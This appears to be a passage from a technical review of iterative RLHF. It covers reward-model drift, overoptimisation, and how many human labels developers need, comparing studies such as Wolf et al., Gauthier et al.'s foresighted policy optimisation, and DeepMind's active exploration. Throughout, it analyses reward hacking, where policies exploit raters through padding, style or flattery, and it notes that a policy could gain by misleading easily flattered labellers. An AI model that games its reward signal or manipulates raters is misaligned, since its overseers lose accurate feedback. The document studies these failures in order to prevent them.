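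Reweighting comes closer than the earlier safeguards to adding knowledge of human preferences, because it recovers information from the existing human judgements that the first reward model lost in training. It works best after a small change in the policy, before the reward model has become much less accurate.

### Reading the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a reward model that receives both the answer and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts each word. An added attention layer picks out the useful parts of the hidden states. After every training step, R2M trains this layer and its scoring layer on its own highest- and lowest-scored answers, treating them as winner and loser. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt.

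This raised a Llama-3-8B policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the answers got slightly shorter. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons labelled by GPT-4 rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

The hidden states help only after the reward model has been trained to use them. Without that training, the win rate was 24.4%, below the ordinary reward model's. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%. Retraining only the scoring layer on the model's own labels, with no hidden states, gave 31.0%, so self-training could account for a little under half of the gain.

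R2M is therefore a self-trained rater, and like the others it can reinforce its own mistakes. The policy's hidden states don't contain a person's verdict on the answer, but they may reflect earlier human judgements. Meta trained its chat version of Llama 3 on several rounds of human preferences, and a reward model that reads the policy's hidden states might pick up some of what the policy learned from those preferences. That knowledge would come from outside the reward model's own training data. But the loop is changing the policy, and Huang and colleagues don't report what happens to this knowledge over a very long run.

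### Staying where the rater is reliable

Developers can also choose prompts on which the reward model is less likely to be wrong. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for two reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, more than half of them labelled by people, and took the prompts for reinforcement learning from the same dataset. Prompts unlike those in this dataset often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

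They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, since later stages could check those answers by rule or by running the code. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts in this stage had lowered the score by 2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark.

The size of the reward model mattered as well. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same kind of preference data and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. The policy trained with the largest had a much more stable answer length and did best on Arena-Hard with style control. The smallest reward model scored 92% on RewardBench and the largest 95%. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better of two existing answers, and this kind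 of test did little to predict how differently the two would behave as raters.

With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the team needed extra measures to keep training from collapsing. One averages the loss within each answer first, so that long answers don't dominate. Another squeezes the scores for each prompt into the range from −1 to 1, so that a single extreme score can't have a huge effect. All three of these runs also had the same weak KL penalty:

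| Measures added | Best step before collapse | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Loss averaged within each answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| The same, with bounded scores | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The last measure allowed 400 more steps of training. The ordinary Arena-Hard score rose by two points, but the style-controlled score and the mathematics score fell slightly. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the extra steps improving the policy's style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without a KL penalty or the other measures, and the results were about as good or slightly better.

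Unlike a KL penalty, a larger reward model can generalize better from the same human choices because it learned more in pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that the smaller models tended to score answers more on style than on overall quality.

A large reward model can still make systematic errors. After training against the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning policy improved on almost every benchmark, but its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues partly attributed this to the reward model, which favoured qualities people like even when they conflicted with the instructions. Choosing familiar prompts couldn't prevent this, because the policy still generates its own responses. The score recovered after a later stage in which a program checked whether each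 answer followed its instructions, and reached 83.7% in the finished model.

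## Does retraining the reward model on fresh human labels stop the drift?

Unlike the safeguards described so far, the older loop brings in new human judgements by retraining the reward model in every round on people's comparisons of the latest answers. Anthropic and Meta both worked this way, but they reported little about how much drift the fresh labels prevented from one round to the next.

Two simulation studies seem to disagree on this question. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation shrank as they repeated the retraining. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can reinforce the errors it is supposed to correct. In both studies, all the labels came from a model instead of people.

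### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions, using a 7-billion-parameter gold rater in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold rater labelled the better one. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.0001), so it did very little to limit overoptimisation.

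After one round, the policy's true reward collapsed to below zero on the gold rater's scale once its KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the SFT model still had a positive true reward at that divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward narrowed over the rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every variant.

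The study's main contribution is a comparison of the decisions a developer has to make in each round:

| Decision | Options | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels train the reward model? | The latest 1,000; a sample of the same size from all rounds; all labels so far | Pooling all labels was best, and the sample was slightly better than the latest labels |
| Which reward does the policy maximise? | The latest reward model's; the average or lowest score from all reward models so far; that of one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
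| Where does the policy start? | The SFT model; a blend of old and new weights; the latest policy | The SFT model was the most reliable start and the latest policy the worst |

Combining reward models worked much better when they had 160 million parameters. By round 4, taking their average or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the labels. Each model was trained on a different policy's answers, so these models may have shared fewer errors than the ensemble members in the previous section, which were all trained on the same comparisons.

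### More labels or fresher ones?

By round 4, pooling gives the reward model 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, and those labels cover the answers of four different policies. Part of the gain could come from the extra data alone, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do clearly better than chance. That threshold may not apply in a different set-up.

The runs that used only the latest labels help separate the two effects. In every round of those runs, the reward model started from the same checkpoint and had 1,000 labels, and the policy restarted from the SFT model. The main difference between rounds was which policy had written the labelled answers. The fourth round still did much better than the first, especially at large KL distances. This fairly directly supports the idea that reward models fail because the policy moves away from the answers they were trained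 on, although this configuration had only four random seeds while the others had eight.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reports that reward hacking persisted after a single round of labelling the current model's outputs, both in writing clinical notes and in a controlled test of sycophancy. Few of those labels covered the outputs that later training would favour.

Most of pooling's advantage seems to come from having more labels. A sample of 1,000 labels from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, while pooling everything did clearly better than both. Wolf and colleagues didn't test collecting all 4,000 labels on the SFT model's answers before training began, so their results don't show how much a developer gains by spreading a fixed number of labels over several rounds. Anthropic's test with equal-sized datasets, in which fresher data did better, is still the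 better evidence on that point.

### Starting again from the SFT model

Discarding the trained policy after every round does not waste the whole round, because the reward model keeps what it learned from that policy's mistakes. The new policy starts without those mistakes.

In the runs that continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled labels the same way but restarted from the SFT model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after so much training. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy still writes. The new labels probably also become less useful, since comparing two nearly identical bad answers reveals little about what a good one looks like.

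The compromise is to average the weights of the previous starting point and the policy that training produced from it:

next start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · trained policy

Setting η to 0 restarts the policy, and setting it to 1 continues from the latest one. The blend improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

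In Ackermann and colleagues' 2026 experiments, continuing from the latest policy and resetting the reference to it gave better results, which seems to favor continuing over restarting. But one of their runs with resets used β = 0.3, 3,000 times the penalty here. Their policies had probably not gone far past their peak when the reference was reset. Continuing may work well if the developer stops each round in time, but a restart is safer because it doesn't depend on knowing when to stop.

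A restart needs a reward model that can guide a policy throughout training, which isn't guaranteed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which reward functions learned alongside one policy failed to train a new one. Its repaired reward functions trained new policies well in three simulated control tasks, but in the blood glucose task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the original had. Pooling should help, because the reward model keeps its labels on early answers as well as late ones.

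### What the retraining missed

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores, because a reward model can be right on average but badly wrong about the few answers it rates highest. They rescaled the scores from the reward model and the gold rater to the same mean and spread, then measured the difference between the two distributions using maximum mean discrepancy. The difference shrank as the policy began to write answers like those in the training data, then grew again as the policy moved further away. This happened in every round, most quickly in the first. The statistic can understate the problem because it ignores which answer received which score, so it would not detect a reward model that gave the right set of scores to the wrong answers.

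A larger repair in a different experiment also left errors that the policy could exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes adding about 15,000 preference pairs to a reward model's original 30,000 to target behaviours that a policy had already exploited. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one. When a policy was trained against it, scores on the MindEval benchmark rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, and most of the exploits were new. The experiment tested one targeted repair, not a series of rounds with fresh human labels, but it shows that correcting only known faults gives little protection.

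### A game between the policy and its rater

Gauthier and colleagues offer a theory of why retraining might keep failing. They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by producing the answers that the rater labels, and the reward model responds by fitting those labels.

Let θ be the policy's weights and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the average score minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) stands for the weights that the reward model would have after retraining on answers from policy θ. Once retraining is taken into account, the policy's objective is J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

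full gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which shows how to raise the score if the reward model stays as it is. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the answers would change the reward model at the next retraining, and how that would affect the score. Standard methods such as PPO leave out the second term, so the policy can move towards answers that the reward model overrates, even though labels on those answers would lower their scores.

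The earlier example shows the consequences. An answer x hundred words long has a true value of 4x − x², which peaks at 4 when the answer is 200 words long. Suppose the reward model can only fit a line through zero, score = w · x, and length carries a penalty of 0.1x². After every small change in length, the rater gives the true value of the current answer and the reward model refits, which sets w to 4 − x.

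At 100 words, w is 3, so longer answers score higher and training lengthens them. At 200 words, w is still 2, so training continues past the best length. It stops at 333 words, where the slope of the score equals the slope of the penalty, 4 − x = 0.2x. The true value there is only 2.22.

The reward model scored each answer correctly when that answer was labeled, but training on the labels for long answers has made it worse at judging good ones. It now gives a 200-word answer a score of 1.33, when the true value is 4, so training doesn't push the policy back toward that length.

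The steering term is −x, because a longer answer lowers w at the next refit (dw/dx = −1) and the score changes by x for every unit of w. Adding it makes the full gradient 4 − x − 0.2x − x, which reaches zero at 182 words, where the true value is 3.97.

### Settling down in the wrong place

The loop in this example settles at 333 words, where retraining returns the same reward model and further optimisation returns the same policy. Wolf and colleagues discuss this kind of endpoint in an appendix, using a theory of predictions that change what they predict. They call a reward model stable if retraining it on answers from the policy optimised against it returns the same reward model, and they suggest that such a model would not be overoptimised. This example is a counterexample, because the reward model is stable and accurate about the current answer, yet the policy writes answers that are far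 too long.

A real loop is also not certain to settle. The theorem that would guarantee settling applies only if small changes in the reward model produce only small changes in the answers. Wolf and colleagues note that training with PPO generally breaks this condition, because a small change in the rewards can greatly change which policy is best.

The size of the error in the example depends on which answers the rater compares. If the rater compares the current answer with a fixed 100-word answer, the reward model sets w to 3 − x. If the rater compares two current answers of slightly different lengths, the reward model sets w to 4 − 2x, which is the true slope at that length.

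| Label the reward model receives | Final length | True value |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the current answer | 333 words | 2.22 |
| Current answer against a fixed 100-word answer | 250 words | 3.75 |
| Two current answers of slightly different lengths | 182 words | 3.97 |
| True value of the current answer, with the steering term added | 182 words | 3.97 |

When both answers in a comparison are fresh, ordinary retraining ends up exactly where the foresighted policy does. The example is much simpler than a language model, but the difference between the rows matters for the two studies. In Wolf and colleagues' loop, the policy wrote both answers in each pair, while in Gauthier and colleagues' language-model test, one answer always came from a frozen model.

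### Correcting the score in advance

Gauthier and colleagues call their remedy foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). Computing the exact steering term would be far too expensive for a large model, so they use an approximation. If the rater gives true values U, the adjusted score is

r − γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

Here ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction raises the score of an underrated answer and lowers the score of an overrated one, with a larger drop if a label on that answer would change its score a lot.

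This version needs the true value of every answer under consideration, which defeats the purpose of having a reward model. A second version, called lookahead, uses the reward model's latest update to estimate the error. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, lookahead lowers it further, on the assumption that the answer is still overrated.

When a policy takes account of its influence on its own rater, the exact steering term gives a bonus to any answer that would make the retrained reward model score the policy's answers higher overall. If the labels are accurate and the reward model is capable, the best way to earn that bonus is to write better answers, but if the labellers are easy to flatter, it might be to mislead them. The approximation is safer in this respect because it counts only an answer's effect on its own score, and a correct label always moves that score towards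 its true value.

The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that retraining has a single best outcome. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 points during one of their simulations, and it failed at all of them. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction computed from the full formula.

### Collapse in a simulated world

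In the main toy experiment, each answer is a list of ten numbers, and its true value peaks at 10 when the list matches a target. The reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 steps towards a higher score from the reward model, five new answers are labelled with their true values, and the reward model trains on the latest 50 labels.

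The standard policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away. With the FPO correction, which used the true values, it reached the target. Results were similar across five random seeds.

An even simpler version has a linear reward model and answers made of 50 numbers, only three of which affect the true value. The standard policy put more and more into the other 47. Gauthier and colleagues prove that in an idealised form of this loop, every answer lies along the direction set by the reward model's initial weights. Retraining can change how far the policy goes in that direction, but the labels provide no information about any other direction.

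The most useful results are in an appendix, where they varied the standard loop without adding FPO:

| Reward model | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 32 units | Latest 50 | Far from the best true value |
| Two layers of 256 units | Latest 50 | Collapse largely gone |
| Two layers of 32 units | Latest 1 or latest 500 | No reliable improvement |
| Two layers of 32 units | All | Close to the best true value |

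So either a larger reward model or a complete history of labels was enough to prevent most of the damage, without any foresight. The rater gave 20,000 labels in each run, and the runs in the last two rows differed only in how many of them the reward model kept. Even 500 labels cover only the latest 100 of 4,000 rounds, and by then a drifting policy may have stopped writing anything close to the target.

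### A small test with Llama

Gauthier and colleagues then tried FPO on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest score, with or without the correction. The reward model then trained on one comparison between that answer and an answer from a frozen copy of Llama. They updated only the reward model's last layer, which has fewer than a thousand weights.

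Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the finished policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, many of which invite a popular misconception.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true labels against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |

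The first result is hard to apply to real training because FPO with true labels needed the stand-in human to judge all eight answers at every step. That came to 4,000 judgments, on top of the 500 comparisons used to train the reward model. A developer who had people judge all eight answers could just train on the one they liked best.

Lookahead FPO is the practical version, and its lead is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both p-values account only for variation between questions. Each method had a single training run, so another random seed could change the result.

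A bigger problem is that the stand-in for the human rater is the same Llama model that the policy started from, and it scores an answer by the probability it assigns to the words. "True" quality in this test therefore means something close to "sounds like the starting model", and a correction based on it may work partly as a KL penalty. Gauthier and colleagues didn't compare any of the policies with the untrained model, so FPO could have done better by changing the policy less. Without that comparison, the test also doesn't show that standard retraining made the language model worse, and the evidence for collapse comes only from the toy experiments.

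Some of the printed answers also suggest that FPO with true labels made the policy more evasive. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the standard policy correctly answered that none do, while the FPO policy answered that it couldn't provide information. The judge had instructions to penalize confident false statements, which may have favoured a policy that often declined to answer.

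### Why do the two studies disagree?

Some of the disagreement disappears once the set-ups are side by side.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama test |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the human | 7-billion-parameter gold rater | Frozen copy of the starting policy |
| New comparisons for the reward model | 1,000 per round for four rounds | One per step for 500 steps |
| Old comparisons | Pooled, sampled or dropped | Dropped after use |
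| Reward model | New model trained each round | Same model, last layer only |
| Policy | Restarted, blended or continued | Continued |
| Random seeds | Eight in most configurations | One |

Keeping old labels helped in both studies that tested it. The toy experiment nearly succeeded with old labels and collapsed without them. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, keeping old labels worked best, but reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 labels also improved. Dropping old labels is therefore not enough by itself to cause collapse. Those 1,000 labels covered a wide range of instructions, and Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to the SFT model before using the new reward model.

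The reward model's capacity is also a plausible cause. The toy loop stopped collapsing when the network grew from 32 to 256 units per layer, and Wolf and colleagues got better results with 160 million parameters than with 70 million. In the length example, a reward model with a second weight for x² could recover the true value exactly from accurate labels at two lengths. It would need both the old label and the extra weight, which may be why history and capacity both matter. But capacity can't explain everything, because retraining still helped when the reward model had only 70 million parameters and the gold rater had 7 billion.

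Restarts probably explain much of the rest. Gauthier and colleagues never restart the policy, and the most similar runs in the other study, which continued from the latest policy, also failed. But a restart isn't always necessary, since the toy policy approached the target without one when the reward model kept every label. Wolf and colleagues used sampled labels when they compared starting points, so their results can't show whether keeping every label would have prevented the continued policies from failing.

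The Llama test varied none of these three things, and its weak result could come from any of them or from the unusual stand-in human. Together, the two studies support pooling labels and restarting much more strongly than they support FPO. Pooling adds only the work of training the reward model on a growing dataset, and nobody has shown that FPO improves a language model whose reward model already keeps its full history.

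Both studies also make retraining easier in one respect than it is in practice, because their stand-in humans are consistent and define what counts as good. Real people disagree, and a preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that when a bias appeared mainly in a policy's better answers, repeated retraining with GPT-4.1 as the rater couldn't fix it without making the policy's answers worse. If labellers like flattery, as ChatGPT's users sometimes did, fresh labels will train the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

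## How many human labels are enough, and where should they go?

How many labels are enough depends on whether a developer wants to match a run in which people labelled everything, keep true quality from falling over the rounds, or only notice when it has fallen. Most published savings are for matching a fully labelled run, which doesn't ensure that quality holds up, because a fully labelled run can overoptimise too. For keeping quality up, the best guide is still Wolf and colleagues' simulation, in which 1,000 new labels a round reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Noticing a fall is a sampling problem, so a developer can calculate fairly exactly how many labels it requires.

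### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the results of offline training on 200,000.

A simulator labelled the answers in place of people. It was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and chose between them at random using that probability, so it sometimes chose the answer with the lower score. The researchers wanted a simulator far more complex than the policy because human choices may also be far more complex.

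They compared four methods, each of which gets one label per prompt:

| Method | Who writes the labelled answers? | When do the reward model and policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The SFT model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, when both start again and train on all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy | Every 64 labels |
| Online with chosen pairs | The current policy | Every 64 labels |

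The periodic method pools labels and restarts the policy, a combination that Wolf and colleagues' results support. The periodic method and both online methods beat offline training. The last method in the table achieved the tenfold saving, and by 20,000 labels it had updated its reward model and policy about 300 times.

An online update works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
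2. For each prompt, the simulator chooses between two of them.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 choices.
4. The policy trains on those pairs and on each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It also trains on two pairs for each of 64 further prompts, which get no labels at all.

The policy therefore trains on about four pairs for every label. Even on the labelled pairs, it learns from the reward model's probability rather than the simulated human's choice, which is used only to correct the reward model.

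The researchers also tried updating the policy directly, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online method, which fits the earlier evidence that a separate reward model is a better judge.

### A small nudge against collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could avoid this by going back to an earlier checkpoint, or delay it by lowering the learning rate, but both cost performance. A small change to the training signal worked better. When the policy trains on answer a from the pair (a, b), the strength of the push is

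signal = p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that a is better and ε is a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge". Each pair counts in both orders. At p = 0.7 and without the nudge, the pushes are +0.2 for the better answer and −0.2 for the worse one. With ε at 0.05, say, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

The paper doesn't explain why this helps. The nudge probably works by adding a slight pull towards what the policy already writes. When the pushes on the two answers cancel, training can make both less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster, and the lost probability can go to text that nobody has sampled or scored.

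The runs that collapsed also got fresh labels after every 64 prompts. So even a constant supply of accurate labels doesn't always prevent quality from collapsing, and no label budget can be enough for every training method.

### Which of 120 pairs?

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the best-performing method chooses one pair to label. Its reward model has 100 small networks on top of a shared backbone, and these networks add less than 5% to the model's size. Each network estimates the probability that one answer beats the other, and the simulator labels the pair for which these estimates vary most.

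Choosing the pair with the highest variance is different from choosing the pair with the closest scores. If all 100 networks put the probability at 50%, the variance is zero, and the label would be random and teach the reward model nothing. If half of them put it at 10% and half at 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a label helps show which half is right. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

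### How far to trust the numbers

The paper also projects that a million labels with this method would match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data. Both curves have the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

with n labels and fitted constants a and b. To get from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold saving at a million, b for the online method has to be about 2.2 times as large as b for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold.

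The tenfold saving was measured with a simulator that both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a method that learned the simulator's biases faster would also score higher. The simulator also supplied labels throughout the run, so the result doesn't show how long quality would last if the labels stopped at 20,000 and the loop continued without them.

### Does choosing pairs beat picking at random?

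Other studies disagree about how much the choice of pairs matters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) reports results as good as or better than those from standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found that its selection method gave almost no gain over random choice in online DPO and made each cycle about 20 times slower. It tested policies of up to 7 billion parameters, using labels from reward models and GPT-5 models.

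The three studies use different rules. Oh and colleagues first pick the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. The second step favours pairs the policy already ranks confidently, which is nearly the opposite of DeepMind's rule. Their result is therefore weak evidence against looking for disagreement within a separate reward model.

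Melikidze and colleagues' new methods also favour large predicted gaps, but to build a dataset for later fine-tuning. A pair with a clear winner and loser can be a good example for the policy yet teach the reward model little. A developer repairing the reward model should probably look for disagreement instead.

Selection did help in one of Oh and colleagues' settings. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. Selection did not improve win rates there, so it helped more by protecting against collapse than by saving labels.

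### Comparing the newest answers with each other

Each label also improves the policy more when the newest policy writes both answers. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran iterative DPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as both labeller and judge. After three rounds, the trained policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when the latest policy had written both answers, and 89.4% when the starting model had written one of them.

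The average rewards differ much more. The paper's table lists −2.63 for the all-new version and −0.02 for the mixed version, but the two entries appear to be swapped, because the main results list −0.02 for the ordinary loop and the text describes the mixed version as the one that stopped improving.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, mixed comparisons, which pair a new answer with an old one, become less informative as the policy improves. A label's Fisher information about the score gap between two answers is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better answer wins. This is 0.25 for equal answers, 0.045 for a gap of three points and 0.000045 for a gap of ten. Once the policy's new answers nearly always beat its old ones, another win gives almost no information about which new answer is best.

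Using only fresh answers can still waste labels. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) give an example with one good answer, worth one point, and two bad ones worth nothing. The method they criticise favours answers whose advantage over a baseline is uncertain. It can keep comparing the two bad answers with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. If the largest possible reward is 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays half a point short of the best for about 11,000 comparisons. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the newest policy with one from the policy just before it.

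### High scores and confident mistakes

High-scoring answers are worth labeling for a different reason. In a typical loop, the model being trained learns to imitate them, so overrating one can do harm, whereas a mistake about a middling answer often doesn't. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were least reliable at high scores. They included some high-scoring answers in their fresh data, but their experiment didn't separate the effect of those answers from that of the rest.

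Labeling high-scoring answers can also catch errors that selecting by uncertainty misses. In the earlier ensemble example, all five reward models overrated the padded answer equally, so a rule that selects answers based on disagreement would never send it to a person. DeepMind's 100 networks are likely to share errors in the same way, because they have a common backbone and learn from the same choices.

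A developer should reserve some labels for randomly chosen pairs, even if that looks inefficient. Random pairs eventually expose any common mistake, including those the reward model makes with high confidence. If padding determines the reward model's choice in one pair in ten, 200 random labels will include about 20 such pairs.

### Leaving the easy pairs to a model

A developer can also have a model label everything and ask people to correct only the doubtful cases. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for a fixed dataset, then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.

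Strong agreement between the reward model and GPT-4o's label suggests that the pair is easy, and the method keeps the label. Very strong disagreement suggests a mistake, so the method flips the label without human review. People label pairs between these extremes, where the reward model gives little support to GPT-4o's choice. The method then trains the next reward model on the human labels and on the model labels that seem most reliable. It repeats each human label several times so that the model labels don't outweigh the human ones.

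| | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Summaries (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels from people | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after corrections | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate after DPO, GPT-4o's labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate after DPO, same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate after DPO, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
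| Win rate after DPO, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are measured against the SFT model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Targeted labels beat a fully human-labelled dataset, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to filtering out noisy human labels. When they ran the procedure for five rounds with no human labels, accuracy on dialogue stayed between 73.5% and 75.7%, so self-training didn't produce the gain.

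However, the accuracy figures are suspiciously high. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with people on only 74% of their early comparisons, which come from the same family of data. The test's "human" labels were probably much more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers' choices, which would make the saving look larger than it would be in practice. The dataset is also fixed, so a share of 6% or 7% was enough to clean one batch of pairs, but a loop needs fresh labels as the policy changes.

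*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) routes labels inside a loop, on mathematics and science questions. The policy answers each question several times, and the method treats the most common final answer as the winner and the least common as the loser. If the answers show little agreement, the pair goes to an "oracle", which stands in for a reliable human. Some pairs with high agreement also go to the oracle, if the question is unlike those on which it has already confirmed the policy's answer. This is a sensible guard against the policy being consistently wrong.

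After four rounds, one policy's accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 34.6% when the oracle labeled random pairs. On harder math problems, the method was less accurate than random choice after the first round, at 8.5% against 11.4%. The method also relies on counting repeated answers, which requires a short final answer that either matches or doesn't, so it wouldn't carry over directly to essays or advice.

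The paper includes a theorem on when machine labels help. Let N_o be the number of correct oracle labels, N_ai the number of machine labels and e the share of machine labels that are wrong. The shortfall from the best policy with oracle labels alone, divided by the shortfall with both, is at least

√(1 + N_ai · (1 − 2e)² / N_o)

The ratio is 1.87 with 1,000 oracle labels and 10,000 machine labels if 25% of the machine labels are wrong, but only 1.05 if 45% are wrong. However, the theorem assumes that the errors are random. Its formula treats 10,000 labels with a 25% error rate as equivalent to 2,500 correct ones, even if all the errors favour padding.

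### What theory guarantees

Theorists have proved upper limits on how many labels a learner needs to get within a given distance of the best policy. The proofs assume that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and that the learner can represent their true reward exactly. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features that never change. When the learner chooses which pairs to label, its shortfall after T labels is then at most about

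d · √(κ/T)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here κ is the largest possible value of 1/[p(1 − p)], the inverse of the information in one label. It is about 22 if no two answers differ by more than three points, and about 22,000 if they can differ by ten.

Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. This rule is useful, but the formula's absolute numbers are much less so. With 4,000 features (roughly what the last layer of a small language model provides) and κ = 22, the formula gives 35 billion labels to guarantee a shortfall of 0.1 points, because it has to cover the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) criticises earlier guarantees on this ground and offers one that depends on how hard the particular problem is.

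The exponential growth of κ comes from comparisons whose result is nearly certain. Chen, Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, avoids this growth by comparing new answers with those of an opponent that improves in stages. Their limit grows with the seventh power of the reward range R instead of exponentially. This settles a theoretical question but would rarely lower a real labeling budget. Taken at face value, R^7 is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21, where the better answer loses about once in two billion comparisons. The proof also requires people's choice probabilities to be linear in known features.

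Li and Yan's guarantee covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of answers. All of these results assume that the reward model can represent what people want, and none accounts for labellers who prefer flattery.

### Auditing the rater

Detecting a decline is a much easier problem. Suppose the reward model agrees with people on 75% of pairs at the start of the loop, and the developer wants to know if agreement later falls to 70%. At each of two checks, people label a random sample of pairs from the current policy. The standard formula, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use as their starting point, gives the number of pairs per check:

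n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

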